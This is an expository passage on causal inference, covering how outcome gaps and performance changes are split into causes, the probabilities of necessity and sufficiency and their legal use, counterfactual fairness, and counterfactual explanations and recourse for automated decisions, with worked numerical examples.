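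Assigning versions at random is enough to estimate the total effect, but not to split it into direct and indirect effects, because users still choose what to ask. People in a hurry might make harder requests and also describe them badly, so an analyst could mistake the effect of bad descriptions for the effect of difficulty. Mediation analysis has to assume that no such factor confounds the mediator and the outcome.

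### Splitting a gap between groups

*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) derives a formula that divides a gap in outcomes between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The spurious part comes from factors that influence the outcome and are associated with the group but not caused by membership in it.

Suppose the bank refuses 40% of applicants from one ethnic group and 25% of other applicants, and its model can use ethnicity, postcode, income and age. Ethnicity may affect where people live and what they earn. The group is also younger on average because of when its families immigrated, and the bank refuses young applicants more often. The formula compares four refusal rates, the middle two of which are invented for this example.

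| Refusal rate | Applicants | Step from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Everyone else, as they are | |
| 27% | Everyone else, had the model treated them as members of the group but with their own postcodes and incomes | Direct: 2 points |
| 36% | Everyone else, had they also had the postcodes and incomes they would have had as members | Indirect: 9 points |
| 40% | The group, as it is | Spurious: 4 points |

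In symbols, let x<sub>1</sub> be the group, x<sub>0</sub> everyone else, y a refusal and W the mediators (postcode and income). The four rates are P(y | x<sub>0</sub>), P(y<sub>x1, W(x0)</sub> | x<sub>0</sub>), P(y<sub>x1</sub> | x<sub>0</sub>) and P(y | x<sub>1</sub>). The middle two are counterfactual, but an analyst can still compute them from ordinary data if the records include every confounder. With Z for the confounders (here, age), the direct effect is

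Σ<sub>z,w</sub> [P(y | x<sub>1</sub>, w, z) − P(y | x<sub>0</sub>, w, z)] P(w | x<sub>0</sub>, z) P(z | x<sub>0</sub>).

We compare the two groups' refusal rates among people of the same age, income and postcode, then average the differences over everyone else's ages, incomes and postcodes.

Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the spurious part with an imaginary company that hires all highly educated applicants and nobody else. In their example, education makes people less religious, so the company hires few believers. In a simulation with 5,000 applicants, the method attributed the whole hiring gap between believers and non-believers to the spurious path through education, and none of it to religion itself or to where believers live.

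An overall gap of zero can also be misleading. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, large direct and indirect effects cancelled out and left almost no gap. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) reports a direct effect of about 3 points in mortgage data that showed no overall gap in loan outcomes.

The split helps in deciding what to change. For a simulated decision rule with a gap of 35 points, Zhang and Bareinboim calculated that the gap would be 28 points without the direct path, 31 without the indirect path and 12 without the spurious path. Merely stopping the rule from using the protected attribute would therefore have left most of the gap.

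Whether a path is acceptable is a separate legal or moral question. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) discuss admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where admission rates differed by 14% in favour of men. Gender could have affected admission directly, or through the department each student applied to. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the direct effect would certainly be forbidden, while many people might accept the effect through department. US law allows some practices that disadvantage a group if they are a "business necessity". *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns this into a rule that the effect along every path not covered by business necessity must be zero.

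The middle rows of the bank table also rely on the disputed idea that we can ask what would have happened if people had belonged to another group. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) describes an alternative that avoids this idea. The analyst imagines changing only a factor such as postcode and measures how much of the gap goes away. If the bank tested a model without postcodes and the refusal rates became 34% and 26%, the gap would have fallen by 7 points, leaving 8. This method requires weaker assumptions than mediation analysis and lets the bank answer the regulator's question about postcodes, but it doesn't explain the remaining 8 points.

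The bank's model makes only the final decision, and the applicants' ages and incomes come from the real world. A generative model, such as a language model asked to describe typical patients, may also get the relations between race, age, income and illness wrong. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) therefore replaces the real-world relations with the model's own, one at a time, and measures how the direct, indirect and spurious effects change at each step.

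### Splitting a change over time

Replacing one part at a time can also explain why a rate has changed. Suppose the company now uses the new assistant for everything. Easy requests fail 2% of the time and hard ones 10%. Three-quarters of requests are easy, so 4% fail overall. Six months later, easy requests still fail 2% of the time, but half of all requests are hard and 14% of those fail, so 8% fail overall.

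The mix of requests and the handling of hard ones have both changed. How much of the 4-point rise we attribute to each depends on which we change first in the calculation.

| Order | Due to the mix | Due to worse handling |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 2 points (4% to 6%) | 2 points (6% to 8%) |
| Handling first | 3 points (5% to 8%) | 1 point (4% to 5%) |
| Average | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |

The 1 point that moves between the columns comes from the additional hard requests, which make up a quarter of all requests and fail 4 points more often than hard requests used to. It would disappear if either the share of hard requests or their failure rate returned to its earlier level, so arithmetic alone can't assign it to one of the two changes.

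*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) recommends averaging each change's contribution over every possible order to get what game theorists call the Shapley value. In the example, this attributes 2.5 points to the mix and 1.5 to the handling. The method treats both changes alike, and the averaged contributions always add up to the total.

Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, argue against averaging when the causal order is known, although two of them also worked on the 2021 paper. They think some of the orders in the average are causally impossible and should not count. Under their rule for weighted averages, we calculate the effect of the change in mix using the old failure rates and the effect of the change in handling using the new mix. Each change then accounts for 2 points.

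Zhou and colleagues' main example is revenue, which equals the number of units sold times the average price. Price also affects how many units people buy. In simulations where only the price mechanism had changed, a standard business breakdown wrongly attributed the change in revenue to units sold, while Shapley averaging and the new method were both roughly right. When both mechanisms had changed, the new method came closer to the true contributions. This comparison favours the new method, however, because they define the true contributions by the causal order that the method follows.

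Following the order makes sense when one cause drives the other, as price drives sales. There is less reason to follow it in the request example, where a faulty update could have come before or after the change in customers. The amount of computation may matter more in practice. According to *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), following one causal path through K mechanisms requires estimates for K combinations of old and new mechanisms, while computing Shapley values requires 2<sup>K+1</sup>. With 20 mechanisms, that is 20 combinations compared with about two million.

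Someone deciding what to repair may not need to divide the rise between the two causes. Restoring the old handling would cut the failure rate from 8% to 6%, a gain of 2 points, and restoring the old mix would cut it to 5%, a gain of 3. The gains add up to more than the 4-point rise because both include the shared point, but each is the correct estimate of what that repair would achieve on its own.

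We can't tell from these figures which failures the changes caused. Out of every 1,000 requests today, 500 are hard, and 70 of those fail, whereas 50 would fail with the old handling. We don't know which of the 70 would have succeeded with the old handling. There may be more than 20, because the update may have fixed some hard requests while breaking others. The points due to the mix are even harder to connect to single failures, since users would never have made some of these requests under the old mix.

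### Finding the mechanism that changed

Real systems have more than two moving parts. Budhathoki and colleagues start from a causal diagram and give each variable a mechanism, meaning the probabilities of its values given its direct causes. Multiplied together, the mechanisms give the distribution of all the variables:

P(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub>) = ∏<sub>j</sub> P(X<sub>j</sub> | direct causes of X<sub>j</sub>).

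To explain a change, this method replaces old mechanisms with new ones and recalculates the outcome each time. In the request example, one mechanism is the mix of easy and hard requests, and the other is the failure rate at each level of difficulty. The method distinguishes a variable whose own mechanism has changed from one that has shifted only because its causes did.

The method assumes that the diagram is correct and stays the same, and that each mechanism can change without altering the others. Sampling error would also make every mechanism seem to have changed a little, because two samples from an unchanged process never match exactly. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore test each mechanism first and assign zero to any that shows no clear change.

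In simulations with known answers, the estimates were close to the truth when they came from a linear equation, which was the right type. With a more flexible machine-learning model, the errors grew as the changes became larger. People who study real systems seldom know the right type of equation.

Budhathoki and colleagues also applied the method to 30,718 records from a 1994 US census dataset, comparing men and women instead of two time periods. Their diagram had arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. They attributed almost all of the income gap to differences in the occupations of equally educated men and women, and almost none to differences in education or in pay within an occupation.

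*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses the same dataset and reports a gap of about 19 points in the probability of a low income, of which about 16 are a direct effect of gender. That seems to contradict the finding about occupation. One possible explanation is that "direct" covers every route a diagram leaves out, so if a diagram doesn't include occupation, any effect of gender through occupation counts as direct. Neither result explains why men and women had different occupations.

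### Why a model's performance fell

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the same approach to explain why a trained model does worse in a new place. The model stays fixed, so the paper attributes the change in its average error to changes in the data. This differs from measuring how much the data changed, because a small change may affect the model's errors more than a large one.

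The method assumes that the causal diagram is known and every variable in it is observed, that the mechanisms change independently, and that anything that occurs in the new place also occurred in the old data. The last assumption is needed because the method gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, which is impossible for a kind of patient who never appeared in the old data.

They show why the causal diagram matters with a model that predicts Y from X. In one version, X causes Y and the average of X rises. In the other, Y causes X and the average of Y rises. The model's error increases by the same amount in both, but the change in X is responsible in the first version and the change in Y is responsible in the second. The amount of error alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

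In their main test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the US Midwest and applied it to 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data so that they would know of at least one real difference. The model's error score rose by 0.0366, and they attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. The method detected the difference they had introduced, which is reassuring, but the true share of the increase due to age is unknown.

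They then added older patients to the training data and retrained the model, which reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. This figure doesn't have to match the 29.5%, because the attribution describes the original model and retraining produces a different one. The attribution was still a useful guide to what to fix. Retraining on all the available data, including the 250 Southern patients, helped less.

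Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. The scans came from 53 patients at four centres, and seven annotators marked them up. A model can do worse in a new setting because the scans look different or because the annotators mark lesions differently.

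| What the researchers changed | Attributed to annotation | Attributed to scans |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| The imaging centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

On average, the larger share went to whatever the researchers had changed, as it should. But the spread is wider than the average in every cell, so the averages are a poor guide to any one annotator or hospital. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining share arose because annotators had marked different sets of patients. They also say the method still needs testing on artificial data with known answers.

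Data can also change when the world hasn't. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If the records show less listening, customers may really be listening less, and more of them will leave. Or the software that matches customers to their listening records may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to leave than before.

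The researchers simulated both problems and estimated the model's performance without the new outcomes, which in practice arrive weeks later. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, and compared the errors of three estimates.

| What really changed | Error if we assume nothing changed | Error if we assume customers changed | Error if we assume recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
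| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Assuming the wrong source of change gave worse estimates than assuming no change, and so did assuming only one source when both had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on older data with known outcomes. This gave the most accurate estimates in most of their tests.

They also followed the streaming model over twelve weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, the software failed to match a substantial share of customers to their profiles, but repairing this would hardly have improved the model. In week 9, the most valuable repair was correcting the units in which the system recorded money. The test that allowed for the change in customers identified this repair, while a test that ignored that change suggested the repair would make the model slightly worse. In week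 12, replacing out-of-date listening records with current ones lowered the F1 score.

The researchers simulated the faults and mostly assumed that engineers had already identified them, though identifying faults is often the hardest part of a real investigation. Their method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The simulated faults hadn't caused the fall, and the researchers could not establish what had.

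## What group figures say about a single case

Failure rates describe a group of cases, but they limit what can be true of one case. If new software fails three times as often as the old version on the same mix of tasks, the old version would have avoided most of the new one's failures. When the two rates are closer together, we may learn very little from them about any single failure.

### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

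Suppose a company randomly assigns tasks to two releases of an AI assistant. On the new release 30% of tasks fail, and on the old one 10% do. Let X be 1 for the new release and 0 for the old, and let Y be 1 for a failure. Pearl defined three probabilities that connect such rates with single cases:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a task that failed on the new release would have succeeded on the old one: P(Y<sub>0</sub> = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).
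- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a task that succeeded on the old release would have failed on the new one: P(Y<sub>1</sub> = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that a task picked at random would fail on the new release and succeed on the old one: P(Y<sub>1</sub> = 1, Y<sub>0</sub> = 0).

A customer whose task has just failed on the new release needs the probability of necessity (PN), while a satisfied user of the old release who is wondering whether to upgrade needs the probability of sufficiency (PS).

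The trial can't measure any of these directly, because each task ran on only one release. But Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the narrowest ranges the data allow. To see how, we sort the tasks by how they would turn out on each release, and write *q* for the PNS.

| | Succeeds on old | Fails on old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on new | *q* | 0.3 − *q* | 0.3 |
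| Succeeds on new | 0.9 − *q* | *q* − 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The trial gives the totals, and the other entries follow from the totals and *q*. No entry can be negative, so *q* lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Random assignment makes the tasks on each release typical of all tasks, so the PN is *q*/0.3, which is between 2/3 and 1. The PS is *q*/0.9, which is between 0.22 and 0.33. The old release would therefore have avoided most of the new one's failures, but most tasks that succeed on the old release would also succeed on the new one.

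For any failure rates p<sub>1</sub> (new) and p<sub>0</sub> (old), the same reasoning gives

max(0, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p<sub>1</sub>, 1 − p<sub>0</sub>).

Dividing by p<sub>1</sub> gives the range for the PN, and dividing by 1 − p<sub>0</sub> gives the range for the PS.

| Fail on new | Fail on old | Range for the PN | PN if the new release never prevents a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
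| 30% | 10% | 2/3 to 1 | 2/3 |
| 30% | 20% | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/4 |

When both releases fail 30% of the time, the average effect is zero. They may fail on exactly the same tasks, in which case the new release caused none of its failures. Or the new release may have fixed every task that used to fail and broken an equal number of others, in which case it caused all of its failures. The upper limit on the share it caused falls below 1 only if the two failure rates add up to more than 100%, because then some tasks must fail on both releases.

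The last column assumes monotonicity, meaning that the new release never prevents a failure. The entry for tasks that fail only on the old release is therefore zero, so the PN takes its lowest possible value and equals the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl consider the name "attributable fraction" misleading because the formula measures attribution only if there is no confounding and monotonicity holds.

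Monotonicity is unlikely to hold for software, since most releases fix some bugs. If chance plays no part, a single task that fails on the old release and succeeds on the new one disproves monotonicity. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) estimates the PN and PS exactly by assuming either monotonicity or a form of conditional independence, and warns that both assumptions may fail in practice.

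The ranges are also calculated as if the failure rates were known exactly. If the company had run only 100 tasks on each release, a 95% confidence interval for the lower limit of 2/3 would run from about 0.36 to 0.83.

### Narrowing the range

Data on what people choose for themselves can narrow the range. Suppose that outside the trial, half of all tasks come from customers who chose the new release, and 20% of those tasks fail. The other half come from customers who kept the old release, and 16% of those fail. According to the trial, 10% of all tasks would fail if everyone used the old release. For the two halves to average 10%, the failure rate among customers who switched would have been 4% on the old release. So of every 20 failures among these customers, at most 4 would have happened anyway, and the PN for their failures is at least 80%.

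This is Tian and Pearl's lower limit for combined data:

PN ≥ [P(Y = 1) − P(Y<sub>0</sub> = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1) = (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 0.8.

It requires the trial and the customer records to cover the same population.

Tian and Pearl give a more dramatic example, in which a family sues a drug company over the death of Mr. A. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, which on its own suggests a PN of only 12.5%. Among patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug. Of these, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoided it. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of every 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it, and the patients who avoided it account for all 28. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the PN is 100%.

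Tian and Pearl say that they contrived these numbers, and the result is very sensitive to small changes in them. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 per 1,000 instead of 14, the range for the PN would have been 0 to 1.

The same data can help Mr. B, who has survived without the drug, decide whether to start it. His risk is the probability of sufficiency (PS), which lies between 0.2% and 3.1%. It can differ from the trial's 1.6%, which is the risk for a random patient, because Mr. B has already avoided the drug and survived.

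Combining trial and observational data can also change who should get a treatment. In *Causes of Effects*, Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) imagine a scarce vaccine that raises survival from 37% to 57% among older people and from 45% to 55% among younger people. The average effect is larger for the old, but the share of people whom the vaccine would save is the PNS, which the trial data can only place at 20–57% for the old and 10–55% for the young. Data on who chooses to get vaccinated could narrow these ranges to 20–40% for the old and 40–55% for the young, and the young would then get priority. The average effect can still be larger for the old only because, in this example, the vaccine also kills some people, including a larger share of the young.

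It also helps to know what kind of case it is. Suppose both releases fail on 30% of tasks, and half the tasks are coding and half are translation. The new release fails on 50% of coding tasks and 10% of translation tasks, while the old release fails on 10% of coding tasks and 50% of translation tasks. For a coding failure on the new release, the PN is at least 80%. Coding accounts for five-sixths of the new release's failures, so the PN for a failure of unknown type is at least 2/3, whereas without the breakdown it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

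In another example from Mueller and colleagues, a drug manufacturer claims credit for its patients' recoveries. Women rarely recovered even with the drug (1 of 110), and men nearly always recovered without it (114 of 116), so almost nobody could have recovered because of the drug. Taking sex into account cut the upper limit on the PNS from 30% to about 1%. In simulations with four causal diagrams, the average range was 22 to 48 percentage points wide without using the diagram, depending on which diagram it was, and about 17 points wide with it.

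Knowing the intermediate steps can help too. Mueller and colleagues describe a drug that affects recovery only through inflammation, which occurs in 10% of patients with or without the drug. Knowing this lowers the upper limit on the PNS from 50% to 10%, because the drug can't have changed the outcome of anyone whose inflammation it didn't change.

### Running both releases on the same task

Unlike a drug company, a software company can rerun a failed task on the old release and see whether it succeeds, as long as both releases are deterministic and the files and websites the task relies on haven't changed. Running a sample of tasks on both releases would fill in every entry of the first table and give the value of *q*.

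Chance limits this method. Suppose the company runs one task many times, and the new release fails 30% of the time and the old release 10%. Even for this one task, the PN of a particular failed run can be anywhere between 2/3 and 1, depending on how the two releases' random draws are coupled. If the draws are independent, the PN is the old release's success rate on that task, 90%. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that this is the right answer when a model includes every relevant cause and some chance remains.

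However, tasks usually differ, and ignoring this can make the 90% too high. Suppose a fifth of tasks are hard and fail 90% of the time on the new release and 50% on the old. The rest fail 15% of the time on the new release and never on the old. The overall failure rates are still 30% and 10%. With unrelated draws, the old release would have avoided half of the new release's failures on hard tasks and all of its failures on the others. Hard tasks make up 60% of the new release's failures, so the average PN is 70%.

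The company could find the 70% by rerunning each failed task once on the old release and counting the successes. It would have to rerun each task many times to find out which failures have a PN of 50% and which have a PN of 100%.

### Relative risk and "more likely than not"

Courts face the same problem when someone blames an illness on a drug or a chemical. They often apply the but-for test, under which the defendant's conduct counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In a civil case, the claimant usually must show that causation is more likely than not, which corresponds to a PN above 50%.

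The relative risk (RR) is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Without confounding, the PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, which is above one half whenever the RR is above 2. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a 1982 ruling on swine flu vaccinations and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The court held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, the vaccine more likely than not caused a given case among vaccinated people.

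The rule doesn't work in reverse. Failure rates of 30% on the new release and 20% on the old give an RR of 1.5, but the PN could be anything from 1/3 to 1. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, also argues that an RR below 2 does not by itself show whether causation is more or less likely than not.

Even an RR above 2 helps a claimant only if they resemble the people in the study. Courts therefore distinguish between whether a drug can cause an illness (general causation) and whether it did so in the claimant's case (specific causation). *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* describes a suit by more than 3,000 women who said that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court would consider general causation only for the highest dose, 80 mg. It found no proof of specific causation in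 the two test cases, and Pfizer won.

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland objected in 1989 to treating the attributable fraction as the probability of causation. An exposure may bring forward an illness or death that would have happened later anyway, and courts also count this as causation, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*.

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the problem using two exposed people, A and B, and their unexposed twins. A dies during the study, A's twin dies later in the study, and B and B's twin survive it. Half of each group has died by the end, so the RR is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though the exposure hastened A's death. Similarly, if a new release crashed after five minutes in sessions that would have crashed after an hour on the old one, a count of crashed sessions would show no difference.

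Greenland (1999) reports in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* that this error had become common enough among expert witnesses to enter judicial precedents and legislation. The objection mainly helps claimants. When risks are compared over a fixed period, counting hastened outcomes as caused can only raise the probability of causation, so an RR above 2 remains good evidence for a claim, but it is a mistake to reject a claim merely because the RR is lower.

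Schachtman Law replies that these objections may be true but that the burden of proof stays with the party alleging causation. It adds that if the risk is concentrated in some group, researchers can calculate that group's relative risk. Both replies have some force. A claimant who can show only that the PN is between 1/3 and 1 has not shown that it exceeds 1/2, and the coding example shows how informative a breakdown by group can be. But a claimant can lose for lack of proof even if the PN is above 1/2. Studying a narrower group also leaves the problem of timing, because an exposure can hasten deaths in that group without changing how many people die by the end of the study.

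### Dawid's objection and Pearl's answer

The statistician Philip Dawid is wary of counterfactuals about individuals. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he points out that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions we make about it, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. In the two-release example, a model with *q* = 0.2 and a model with *q* = 0.3 predict the same trial results, but the first gives a PN of 2/3 and the second gives a PN of 1. Dawid holds that if no observation can distinguish two models, they should lead to the same conclusions, so the trial can't justify choosing either PN.

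Dawid also objects to the determinism behind such models, which he called fatalistic. In these models, each person has a fixed response to the treatment and a fixed response to its absence, even though only one of these will ever occur.

Pearl (2000) argues in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* that counterfactuals are ordinary scientific predictions in a different form. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at another current. We can't pass two currents through the resistor at once, but we can test the law by changing the current.

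Pearl applies this to one of Dawid's examples: "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Pearl reads a "yes" as a prediction that aspirin will help this person with the next headache. Researchers could test this by following people through many headaches to see whether those whom aspirin seemed to help once are more likely than average to benefit again. Pearl also argues against Dawid that if a counterfactual conclusion has no practical consequences, errors in its assumptions are harmless, and if it has some, they can be used to test the conclusion.

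The aspirin test works only if people respond in much the same way each time, as Pearl acknowledges. That assumption is reasonable for a resistor or deterministic software, but less so for a headache, and the test can't be repeated on someone who has died. The dilemma also doesn't cover cases like Mr. A's. A verdict that the drug killed him has serious consequences for both sides, but paying the damages doesn't show whether he would have lived without the drug. Pearl is more persuasive in arguing that if we avoided counterfactuals altogether, we couldn't answer such questions with even a range.

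Dawid never rejected such questions. Pearl notes that Dawid's 2000 paper treated the one about aspirin as valid and important, and in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me." He worries that the answers can look more precise than the data allow, so in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* he and Monica Musio give the answer as an "interval of ambiguity". In the simplest case, their interval is the same as Tian and Pearl's.

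Dawid and Musio still think part of the ambiguity is a matter of choice. They discuss US states that sued tobacco companies for the extra healthcare costs that resulted from the companies hiding the dangers of smoking. If the companies had been honest, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, and their healthcare might have cost more in total. The states' claim makes sense only if we imagine people who were healthier but lived no longer, and a court cannot use data to decide whether to imagine that.

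Beckers proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. Pearl's method makes chance processes deterministic by adding unobserved variables, and Beckers shows that these variables sometimes can't correspond to anything real. He therefore agrees with Dawid in rejecting universal determinism, but keeps counterfactuals by treating the outcomes under different conditions as independent draws. He thinks this suits systems that people have built, including AI systems, because we can list all their causes. His approach also treats a program's random number generator as an irrelevant detail. That seems right for a general account of how a model behaves, but an engineer who has saved the random numbers from a failed run has good reason to use them.

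### Fairness to a group and to a person

Whether a model treats someone fairly can also depend on whether we look at averages or individuals. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group, with background factors unchanged.

Suppose a test score equals a student's ability, plus 10 points for members of one group, whose schools coach them for the test. A college's model subtracts 10 from these students' scores, so its prediction equals ability. A coached student who scores 60 gets a prediction of 50. If she had belonged to the other group, she would have scored 50, and the model would still have predicted 50. The model is counterfactually fair to her and to everyone else.

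A student from the other group who also scored 60 has a prediction of 60. Among students with the same score, belonging to the coached group therefore seems to lower the prediction by 10 points. Kusner and colleagues explain that such a comparison can show an average effect even when no individual's prediction depends on their group, because it matches people who have the same score but different abilities. If we switched everyone's group and let their scores change accordingly, the average effect would be zero.

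The model is fair here because it uses group membership, and ignoring membership would give coached students a 10-point advantage. Kusner and colleagues describe a similar case in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more likely than others to have accidents. An insurer that considers only the colour of the car overcharges the members of that race. In a linear model, adding race as an input corrects the overcharging.

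An average effect of zero can also hide unfairness to individuals. Suppose coaching adds 20 points to the scores of half the coached students and nothing to the scores of the rest. The model still subtracts 10 points from each, so it favours the first half by 10 points and penalises the second half by 10. Kusner and colleagues warn that opposite effects can cancel out in this way. They add that anyone who says an average hides no such differences is already making a claim about individual counterfactuals.

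"Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner et al., 2017) tested its approach on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from background factors that it assumed were independent of race and sex. The typical prediction error was 0.918 or 0.929, depending on the assumptions, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data. Checking whether the predictions were counterfactually fair required assuming that the causal model was true, and even experiments can't generally settle whether such a model is true. Similarly, if a college knows only that coaching raises test scores by 10 points on average, it can't tell whether subtracting 10 points from every coached student's score is fair to all of them or unfair to all of them.

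## Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have given a different model output, such as "you would have got the loan if you had saved $17,500". These explanations are easy to give because a bank doesn't need a causal model of its applicants' lives or have to reveal how its software works. But they only describe the software, and applicants often want to know more than that.

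David Martens and Foster Provost introduced the method in 2014 for software that classifies documents. To explain why a model had labelled a website as adult content, they found words whose removal would change the label. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell extended the idea to numerical data and proposed using it to explain decisions to the people affected.

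Shmueli and colleagues describe counterfactual explanation as the reverse of causal inference, because researchers fix the "then" part of a counterfactual, such as approval, and search for the "if", instead of fixing the "if" and estimating the "then". Researchers report a standard error for an estimated effect, but a counterfactual explanation can be exactly true of the model, so they judge it by other standards, such as whether it is short, close to the original input and feasible.

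### Finding the nearest approval

Let x be the original application, f(x) its score and y′ the score the applicant wanted. Wachter and colleagues search for the application x′ that solves

min<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes missing the target score y′, and the second is the distance between the new application x′ and the real one. The number λ sets the weight of the first term. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and tries again until the score is close enough to y′.

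An applicant earns $40,000 and has saved $10,000. The bank's formula is income + 2 × savings, in thousands of dollars, so she scores 60, 15 points short of the 75 she needs. The nearest application that passes depends on how we measure distance.

| Distance measure | Nearest application that passes |
|---|---|
| Changes in dollars, added up | Income 40, savings 17.5 |
| Straight-line distance in dollars | Income 43, savings 16 |
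| Percentage changes, added up | Income 55, savings 10 |

Every row is true of the bank's formula, but an applicant who receives only one might draw quite different conclusions about why the bank refused her, depending on which row it is.

Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>,

where MAD<sub>k</sub> is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how far people's values typically lie from the median. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot from person to person. If the deviation is 10 for income and 8 for savings, raising her income to 55 has a distance of 15/10 = 1.5, and raising her savings to 17.5 has a distance of 7.5/8, or about 0.94. The explanation would mention only her savings.

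Adding up absolute changes also tends to give sparse explanations, which alter few features. Straight-line distance tends to spread the change across more features, as the second row of the table shows, because two small changes count for less than one large one. Sparse explanations are easier to understand, but not always easier to act on.

The researchers tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average predicted grade. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With unscaled distances, one of the answers was a grade average of −1.6. The measure they recommended left the grade average alone and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

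A grade average of −1.6 also fails the plausibility requirement, which is that the altered input could belong to a real person. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the program gave it values such as 0.3 and −0.4 until the researchers restricted it to the two codes. Images are harder to deal with because a change too small to see can make a model label a picture differently. Wachter and colleagues say more research is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain such models.

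They also recommend diversity, meaning several explanations that involve different changes. An applicant who can't save another $7,500 may still be able to find a better-paid job. Starting the search from different random points often produces diverse explanations.

### From an explanation to a plan

Algorithmic recourse means actions a person could take to get a better decision. Real actions have side effects, so comparing an application with the nearest approved one is not a reliable way to identify the right actions.

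If our applicant changes only the income on her form, she needs an income of 55. But suppose her savings respond to her income as in the earlier equation, savings = 0.5 × income + U, with her U still at −10. Each extra $1,000 of income then adds 2 points to her score instead of 1, so she needs only $7,500 more. With an income of 47.5, she would have savings of 13.75 and a score of 47.5 + 2 × 13.75 = 75. This smaller increase is enough only once she has had time to save part of it.

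Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search over actions instead of altered inputs. They look for the action *a* with the lowest cost for which

f(x<sub>a</sub>(u)) ≥ the cut-off,

where u is the person's background noise and x<sub>a</sub>(u) is the application they would have after the action. This uses abduction, action and prediction, as in any other counterfactual for one case. Copying the nearest approved input is generally guaranteed to work only if the features the person changes don't affect any others. For example, a farming team might read that a higher rice paddy would give a better yield, and then find that the move also lowers the temperature and leaves the yield no better.

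In a German credit dataset, a model rated a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 as a risky customer. The closest input that the model would approve was the same man at 38. Karimi and colleagues instead advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which they counted as 42% less effort. Across 50 such people, actions copied from the closest approved input took on average 39% more effort than theirs for one type of model and 65% more for another. If the causal equations in their method are right, its recommendations can't take more effort than the copied actions, because it searches for the action that takes the least effort under those equations. The figures therefore show how much effort a correct causal model could save people, but they don't test whether this one was correct.

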